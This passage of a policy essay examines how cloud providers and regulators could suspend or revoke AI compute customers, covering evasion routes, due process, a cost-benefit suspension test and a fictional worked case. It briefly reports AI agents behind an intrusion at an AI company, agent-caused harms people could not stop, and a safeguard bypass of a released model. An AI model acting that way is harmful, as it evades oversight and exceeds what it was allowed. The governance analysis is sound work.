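Freezing is also much safer than deletion. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. A Google employee had left a setting blank, which gave the service a one-year term, and the system deleted it automatically when the term ended. Members could not see their accounts for about a week, and UniSuper relied partly on backups with another provider to recover. A provider that deletes a suspected customer's files on purpose could do the same damage and also destroy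 evidence.

### What a cut-off cannot undo

If the customer has already copied its model, it can keep using it after the account is closed. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 15 H200s, roughly 2 percent of the threshold in the November rule. Serving many users would take more chips, but a small group with a harmful purpose may not need to do that.

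US export rules also cover such copies less fully than they briefly did. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a separate export classification for the weights of certain models, and the Bureau removed it in November along with most of that rule. The January rule's condition on weights applies only to models trained on the chips that rule covers, and the Bureau could enforce it only if it learned of the transfer.

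A customer can move its data before a cloud provider cuts off its services. *The Guardian* reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. According to the newspaper's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft ended its own involvement but probably not the surveillance.

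A customer that has been cut off can also come back through a reseller, which buys computing power in bulk and rents it to its own clients. The provider may know only the reseller's name. The customer's owners can also open an account through a new company. Egan and Heim warn of such shell companies, and of customers that split a large project into pieces below the threshold, as people split bank deposits to avoid the $10,000 limit for reporting cash. Providers could compare their customer lists, but American competition law may restrict such cooperation between rivals. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists share.

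These methods of evasion work better for small jobs than for large ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and a customer usually has to negotiate for them in advance with the provider's sales staff. The provider can fairly easily notice a new company asking for such a cluster. A cut-off is therefore most useful during a large training run, when the customer does not yet have a finished model and cannot easily replace the machines, and much less useful afterwards.

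Suspension reduces oversight less in cargo security than in compute, because officers still see a suspended haulier at its next border crossing. When a compute customer loses its account, the provider can no longer observe it, and its next provider may know nothing about the suspicion. Unless the law requires every large provider to make some basic checks, the customer has no ordinary level of checks to return to.

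If a suspected customer keeps a small allowance of computing power, the provider can still record how much it uses and ask it questions. This weakens the case for closing an account whenever doubt arises. Heim and colleagues note that oversight needs to cover several countries, or AI work will move to those with weaker rules.

But compute has an advantage over goods because, as Egan and Heim observe, a provider can restrict rented computing power at any point, whereas a government cannot take back a chip or control its use after export.

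### When the provider decides

Large cloud companies reserve the right to suspend a customer with little or no warning. Under Google Cloud's standard terms, a customer normally has 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy after Google asks it to. Google can suspend the customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer's use could harm its service or other customers, or that the law requires immediate suspension. Google agrees to explain the basis for an immediate suspension if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it, and to lift the suspension once the problem is resolved. The terms don't provide for an independent reviewer.

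On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services told Parler, an American social network, that it would stop hosting it the following night. Amazon had been sending Parler examples of violent posts for several weeks and had concluded that Parler could not control them. Parler sued for breach of contract, arguing that it was entitled to 30 days to fix the problem. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract allowed immediate suspension or termination if Parler was in breach.

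Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data so the company could rebuild, but gave it little more than a day's notice, which was far too short to move without an interruption. An AI developer that needs thousands of linked chips would probably take longer to find a replacement host.

Parler had no constitutional right to a hearing because the US Constitution generally restricts the government, not private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman complained that her electricity company had cut her off without notice or a hearing. The company had a partial monopoly, the state regulated it heavily, and it had filed its disconnection terms with a state commission. The Supreme Court still held that cutting her off was a private act. A cloud company is less like part of the state than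 that utility was, so a customer it cuts off can normally rely only on the contract and ordinary commercial law.

### When the government is behind the decision

If the Commerce Department ordered a provider to close an American company's account, the company could argue that the government had taken away its contract without due process. It could then ask for the unclassified evidence, as Ralls and Hesai did. The order would reach the provider first, so the customer might learn of it only when its machines stopped.

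Many cases will fall somewhere between a government order and a provider's free choice. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that the government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the company or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was in effect the government's own. A law that merely permits a provider to drop risky customers would not meet that test, but a regulator's letter threatening penalties unless the provider drops a particular customer probably would. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court also ruled that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf.

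The November rule is hard to classify because it requires a licence but does not order anybody to drop a customer. A data centre with one Chinese client just over the threshold may decide that an application costs more than the client is worth. The client would then lose its service because of a government rule, through a commercial decision that no official reviewed. If the data centre applies and the Bureau refuses, the client has no obvious way to respond to the grounds for refusal, because the data centre is the applicant.

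In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, a few days after the EU sanctioned the refiner on 18 July. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49 percent of Nayara. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice and cut it off from its own data and from software it had already paid for. It argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them available.

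Nayara lost email and office software rather than rented chips, but its case is still relevant to compute customers. A multinational provider has to obey several governments. When it is unsure what a new sanction requires, it has good reason to suspend service first, because a breach could bring heavy penalties, while the customer can at most sue. The customer's government may think the service should continue. Nayara recovered its service quickly, but it runs one of India's largest refineries and could get a case before a court within days. A small company would have had much less leverage.

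A provider that acts on a vague rule can therefore treat a customer more harshly than the government intended. Regulators could prevent some of this by stating whether a measure requires an immediate cut-off, allows existing work to finish or only bars new orders. The January and November rules are fairly precise about chips and licences but do not specify what providers should do with jobs that are already running.

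### What the Digital Services Act adds

European customers have a right to reasons even when a private company decides to cut them off. The EU's Digital Services Act covers "hosting services", which store information at a customer's request and include cloud companies. Under Article 17, a host that suspends or ends a service or an account because the customer's information was illegal or broke the host's terms must give the customer a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether the host used automated tools, and how the customer can challenge the decision. The customer must receive it by the date the restriction begins.

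The Act therefore requires an explanation but not a hearing beforehand. It also requires online platforms such as social networks, which spread users' posts to the public, to run a free complaints system and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. Ordinary cloud storage and computing are hosting services but not platforms, so their customers have to rely on the provider's own procedure or go to court.

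Article 17 also probably does not cover every compute customer. It applies if a provider closes an account because it found stolen data or a prohibited model there, since the ground is information the customer stored. It may not apply if the customer lied about its owners or has a parent company under sanctions, since the ground is then the customer's identity. A broad reading might treat the false declaration as information that broke the terms, but the article was written mainly for online content. A customer cut off only for using too much computing power would have an even weaker claim.

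### Reasons and secrecy

A duty to give reasons can conflict with a duty to keep a suspect from learning of an investigation. Banks have dealt with this conflict for decades. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities may not tell the customer it has done so. Egan and Heim want compute providers to report high-risk customers in a similar way, and those reports would be much less useful if the provider had to mention them in the letter closing the customer's account.

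The conflict can leave an innocent customer without an explanation for a long time. In *Shah v. HSBC*, a businessman's bank delayed several transfers in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering, and it would not tell him why. He claimed that the delays led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his assets, costing him more than $300 million. The English High Court ruled for the bank in 2012, accepting that the suspicion was genuine and that the bank could withhold information that might have alerted him to an investigation.

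The Digital Services Act allows a little secrecy. A provider's reasons only have to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so it could cite the contractual ground and leave out the source of a tip. If an authority orders the removal of specific illegal content, it can also decide when the provider tells the customer. That rule does not clearly cover an order to close a whole compute account, so a provider under both duties would need the authority to state in writing what the provider may disclose.

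Cutting off a customer can reveal an investigation even if the provider gives no reason. The customer will notice at once that its machines have stopped, and may destroy records or warn its partners. To avoid alerting suspects in this way, American investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open. Guidance issued in 2007 by the US Treasury's financial-crime unit advises banks to get such a request in writing, and leaves the final decision to them. Investigators might also ask a compute provider to maintain a customer's access so they can learn who else is involved. But this would be riskier if the customer were close to finishing a dangerous model, because it could complete the model and copy it off the provider's machines.

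## A revocation procedure for verified compute customers

Published proposals on compute contain only parts of a procedure for customers who lose access. Heim and colleagues say that an enforcement scheme needs "a process for appeal and corrective action", but they leave the formal rules on who may use large-scale computing power to later work. The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers (Federal Register, 2024) would have let the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other agencies, restrict a specific account on "reasonable grounds" to conclude that somebody was using it for malicious cyber activity. According to the National Law Review, it would also have required providers to plan some form of redress for customers whose information was compromised.

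AI rules in general have the same gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when operation may resume.

The closest match to revoking a compute customer's status is ending a licence for an AI model or its developer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that an American court may require a hearing before the government ends such a licence. The paper relies on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which concerned a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they put up money for possible damages, regardless of who was at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to find a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. By the same reasoning,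 a compute customer's connection with an incident would not alone be enough to end its status.

Mark and Scher accept an exception for imminent danger, such as when officials seize diseased food. They also advise that licences should expire unless renewed on time, because a permanent licence creates a permanent entitlement. Expiry would spare the government some hearings, but a customer that applies for renewal on time should keep its status until the regulator decides. SK hynix lacks this protection.

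### Which cargo rules carry over

| Cargo rule | Verdict | What compute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Usable | A contact outside the suspect account |
| Time to reply | Usable with changes | A day for a first answer, ten days for a full one |
| Emergency withdrawal | Usable with changes | An expiry date |
| Partial sanctions | Usable | Limits on the suspect job first |
| Appeal | Usable with changes | The FAA's timetable, not CTPAT's |
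| Status database | Usable with changes | Access for providers only, with the type of problem shown |
| Reinstatement | Usable with changes | A corrective plan, with a long bar only for fraud |
| Return to ordinary treatment | Unsuitable as it stands | A legal definition of what unverified customers may rent |

Stating the grounds in writing takes almost no effort, and even TSA's emergency rule requires a brief statement of them. An intruder may be reading the customer's email, though, so the provider has to be careful where it sends the statement. It should record an emergency telephone number when it verifies the customer.

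TSA allows 15 days for a reply, and EU customs law allows 30. Either would be far too long if an intruder were copying a model, but reasonable for a less urgent question, such as whether a new shareholder gives a foreign company control of the customer. In that case, the customer could keep its access while it answered.

Partial sanctions work better in compute than at a border because a provider can target the suspicious activity itself. Heim and colleagues mention slowing a customer's access, switching off a single workload or reducing the number of chips.

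The FAA's emergency procedure is the best one to copy because an outside judge rules within days on whether there is an emergency. CTPAT's 180-day appeal could last longer than a training run, and TSA reviews its own decisions.

A suspension also achieves little if the customer can rent the same chips elsewhere the same day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates account suspension as highly feasible, but notes that customers can move to less regulated countries and that suspension does not affect machines they own. A shared database would stop suspended customers from switching to another provider in the same country, which is the easiest route. The EU's 24-hour deadline for recording the withdrawal of an air cargo firm's status would suit such a database. CTPAT's "Not Certified" label would be a poor fit, because other providers would treat a customer whose password was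 stolen like a fraudster. The customer's own clients do not need to see the entry before a final decision because, unlike an airline, they do not rely on it for their safety.

A compute regulator could easily use corrective plans like CTPAT's. The EU's three-year bar on new applications makes sense only for customers that deliberately deceived the regulator, because an AI company that lost large-scale computing power for three years would probably go out of business.

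### What an unverified customer may still rent

The largest gap is that suspended compute customers have no ordinary treatment to return to. If a scheme offers only full access or none, every suspension cuts the customer off completely. Officials will then either hesitate too long or do more damage than the suspicion justifies.

Some proposals imply an answer. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and full checks above a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would refuse unverified users only above a threshold, so they could still use anything below it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have let a provider grant a customer a temporary, restricted account while trying to verify them, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*.

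Egan and Heim's threshold is based on total computation, which is the wrong measure for a suspended customer. Common estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 2,000 H200 chips would take about 290 days to perform that many. A customer under suspicion could therefore keep all its chips for most of a year without reaching the limit. The fallback should limit how many linked chips a customer can use at once.

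Eight chips, the number in a standard server, would be a sensible allowance. A company could still test software and run small models, but it would need about 200 years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. The database should count the allowance across all providers, so that a company can't get eight chips from each of fifty providers.

Even eight chips could be enough to *run* a dangerous model. Eight H200s have 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough for a model with a trillion weights compressed to one byte each. So if the provider suspects that a customer holds a stolen or dangerous model, it should keep the frozen files out of reach of the smaller account, and the regulator may have to refuse the allowance. Otherwise, a suspended customer should get at least what a stranger could rent.

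### When to act before a hearing

A simple test compares the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, h the harm per day of leaving access on, and c the customer's loss per day if the provider wrongly cuts it off. Leaving access on has an expected cost of p × h per day. Cutting it off costs (1 − p) × c. The provider should suspend when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (h + c).

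Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, or $144,000 a day. With idle staff and delays, a wrongful suspension might cost the customer $200,000 a day. If a real intruder would do $1.8 million of harm a day, the provider should suspend access when the probability of an intruder exceeds 0.2 / (1.8 + 0.2), or 10 percent. Fairly weak evidence is enough because the harm from an intruder is nine times the loss from a wrongful suspension.

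Partial limits change this result considerably. Suppose the provider can block the suspicious job and all large outgoing transfers, which prevents 80 percent of the harm and costs an innocent customer only $20,000 a day. The expected daily costs are then:

| Chance that the threat is real | Leave access on | Partial limits | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18,000 | $23,400 | $198,000 |
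| 15% | $270,000 | $71,000 | $170,000 |
| 40% | $720,000 | $156,000 | $120,000 |

Partial limits are the cheapest choice when the chance is between about 1.4 and 33 percent. The threshold for full suspension rises from 10 to 33 percent because the benefit of going beyond partial limits must outweigh the extra cost. A provider that can impose partial limits should therefore act earlier but suspend customers less often.

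Faster review does not change these thresholds, because the harm and the loss both build up day by day. It does reduce the cost of a wrongful suspension, from $6 million over 30 days to $1 million over five. When the harm happens all at once, faster review also lowers the threshold. If an intruder is about to steal a model worth $18 million, and a suspension lasting ten days before review would cost an innocent customer $2 million, the threshold is 10 percent. With review after two days, it drops to about 2 percent, so an authority that promises a quick hearing can justify acting on weaker evidence.

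The test needs a correction for stolen credentials. It assumes that a suspension causes no loss if the threat is real, but a customer whose credentials were stolen is innocent and loses c whether or not the threat is real. The condition becomes p × h > c, which raises the 10 percent threshold to about 11 percent. The difference is larger when h and c are close.

Often nobody can estimate h, but an official can instead calculate how large h would have to be to justify suspension. With a 5 percent chance and a loss of $200,000 a day, the harm would have to exceed $3.8 million a day. The official may be able to judge whether that much harm is plausible even without a precise estimate.

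The formula is least reliable for irreversible harm. If a customer might be helping someone make a biological weapon, a daily average means little, and it would be reasonable to act on a much smaller chance than the formula suggests. Cutting off a customer can also cause irreversible harm, so if the chips run a hospital's software, c must include harm to patients.

Officials also have a reason to get the numbers wrong, because they will take the blame for a threat they missed, while a wrongful suspension harms the customer. They should write down their estimates of all three quantities when they decide, so that a judge can review them later.

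### A worked case: 2,000 chips and an unknown user

This fictional case assumes that Congress has created a verified status, a regulator in the Commerce Department and an independent judge to hear appeals.

Ferrant Materials, a verified American company, rents 2,000 H200s. It uses 1,400 to train a model that predicts how battery materials behave and 100 to answer clients' queries. The other 500 are idle. At hour 0, somebody uses a contractor's access key from an unfamiliar network, starts an unexplained job on the idle chips and tries to copy Ferrant's stored model.

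| Time | Who acts | What Ferrant is told | Running jobs and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The provider blocks the key and limits the account | Nothing yet | The new job pauses; the stored model cannot leave; training and client queries continue |
| Hour 1 | The provider contacts Ferrant and the regulator | By phone and in writing: which key, what it did, what is blocked | No change |
| Hour 24 | The regulator considers Ferrant's first answer, then orders a suspension or ends the limits | The grounds, the expected harm and why limits are not enough | Training saves its progress and stops; client queries continue; Ferrant's staff get eight chips |
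| Day 3 | Ferrant's last day to dispute the emergency | The unclassified evidence, or a summary of it | No change |
| Day 8 | The judge rules on the emergency | The ruling, with reasons | Jobs restart if Ferrant wins |
| Day 11 | Ferrant's full reply is due | Any new evidence since the order | Files stay frozen, and nobody deletes them |
| Day 31 | The regulator restores or revokes the status, or the suspension lapses | The decision, any conditions and how to appeal | Full access returns, or Ferrant keeps the eight chips and may collect files that are not evidence |
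| Day 101 | The judge decides any appeal | The final decision | As the judge orders |

At hour 0, the provider's staff put the chance of a real intrusion at 15 percent, because contractors travel and often log in from unusual places. At that probability, partial limits are the best choice. At hour 6, Ferrant replies that the contractor is genuine. But the contractor does not answer the phone, and its registered address is a mail-forwarding office, so the estimate rises to 40 percent and the regulator orders the suspension.

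An intrusion can be stopped before anyone identifies the intruder. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped one without knowing where it came from, as Perez recounts. OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later.

The time limits come from existing rules:

- Acting at hour 0 follows TSA's emergency withdrawal in the eCFR, except that the provider closes the connections first and gives notice within the hour, because models are so quick to copy.
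- The 24 hours for a first answer match the EU's hearing period for undeclared goods.
- Ferrant has two days to dispute the emergency and the judge has five to rule, as in FAA cases.
- The ten days for a full reply come from the procedure that CBP proposed for customs brokers in 2013.
- The suspension lapses after 30 days, the length of a first AEO suspension. The regulator has 20 days after Ferrant's reply to decide, close to the 15 working days in CBP's proposal for immediate suspensions.
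- Ferrant has ten days to appeal and the judge has 60 to decide, again as in FAA emergency cases.

On day 8, the judge keeps the unexplained job frozen but lets the training restart. Ferrant has replaced all its keys, and the logs show that the contractor never touched the training code. On day 27, the regulator finds that the contractor sold its key and that Ferrant had ignored a warning about shared accounts. It restores Ferrant's status on condition that the company issues hardware keys within a week and accepts closer monitoring of its logins for 90 days, the same length as CBP's conditional reinstatement of Seko. If Ferrant had secretly rented its chips to the unknown user and lied about it, the regulator would have had good reason to revoke Ferrant's status.

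The training job was idle for a week, from hour 24 to day 8, and at $3 per chip-hour its 1,400 chips cost about $700,000 over that week. Making the provider pay would give it a reason not to report the next intrusion, while making Ferrant pay would charge it for a danger that its training job never posed. The government ordered the suspension, so it should cover the rent when a judge finds a job safe to restart. Congress would have to authorise the payment.

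### Time for a bad actor

Notice, replies and appeals can give a dangerous customer time to finish its work or hide the evidence. In an emergency, the procedure avoids most of this risk because the provider cuts off access first. Ferrant gets 11 days to write its full reply, but an intruder gets no further access during that time, so a longer procedure would mainly burden the customer.

The objection is stronger in ordinary cases, where the customer keeps its access while it answers. A dishonest customer could use ten days to train its model further or move its data to another country. The provider can block large transfers in the meantime, but the customer could also learn from the notice what gave it away. The notice should therefore identify the suspicious conduct without explaining how the provider detected it. If even that would ruin an investigation, the regulator should be able to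 delay the notice for a fixed period, after giving the judge a specific reason. A general fear of tipping off suspects should not be enough, as it was not for the court in Hesai's case.

Some evidence suggests that failing to act is the more common mistake. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where AI agents caused the harm, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, and where the harm was economic or informational, they mostly lacked the legal authority. The data cannot settle which mistake is more common, because a collection of harmful incidents will contain few cases where somebody wrongly stopped a safe system. But GAO's audit of CTPAT also found more delay than haste. A hearing does not seem to have been the main obstacle in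 either case.

### Error and political pressure

The opposite objection is that officials who can cut off access quickly will do so carelessly, or against companies they dislike. An order in June 2026 shows why this concern is serious. Three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from that model and a more powerful version. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

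The government pointed to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass, access returned in stages, with a worldwide relaunch on 1 July. The government may have been right about the weakness, since Anthropic fixed it. But the order gave the company no time to propose a narrower remedy, and it cut off many users who posed no danger.

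This procedure would have limited the damage in the Ferrant case. The regulator would have had to state the expected harm and explain why partial limits were not enough. A judge would have ruled on the emergency within about a week, and the order would have lapsed after 30 days. The regulator should also publish each year how many emergency suspensions it imposed and how many it later reversed, which TSA does not have to do. Mark and Scher recommend documenting the evidence against each company, so the government can show it has not singled one out without reason.

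Even with these safeguards, a determined government could shut a company down for a week before the judge ruled, and courts often defer to officials on national security. Two courts issued opposite rulings in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so even a prompt review can leave the question open for months.

Officials could also avoid the procedure by asking a provider to drop a customer voluntarily. Such requests can work. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed a model release that same June because the government asked it to, although the company objected. The statute should treat a suspension at an official's request as the government's own decision. The provider would have to report the request to the regulator, and the customer would get the same grounds, deadlines and judge as Ferrant.
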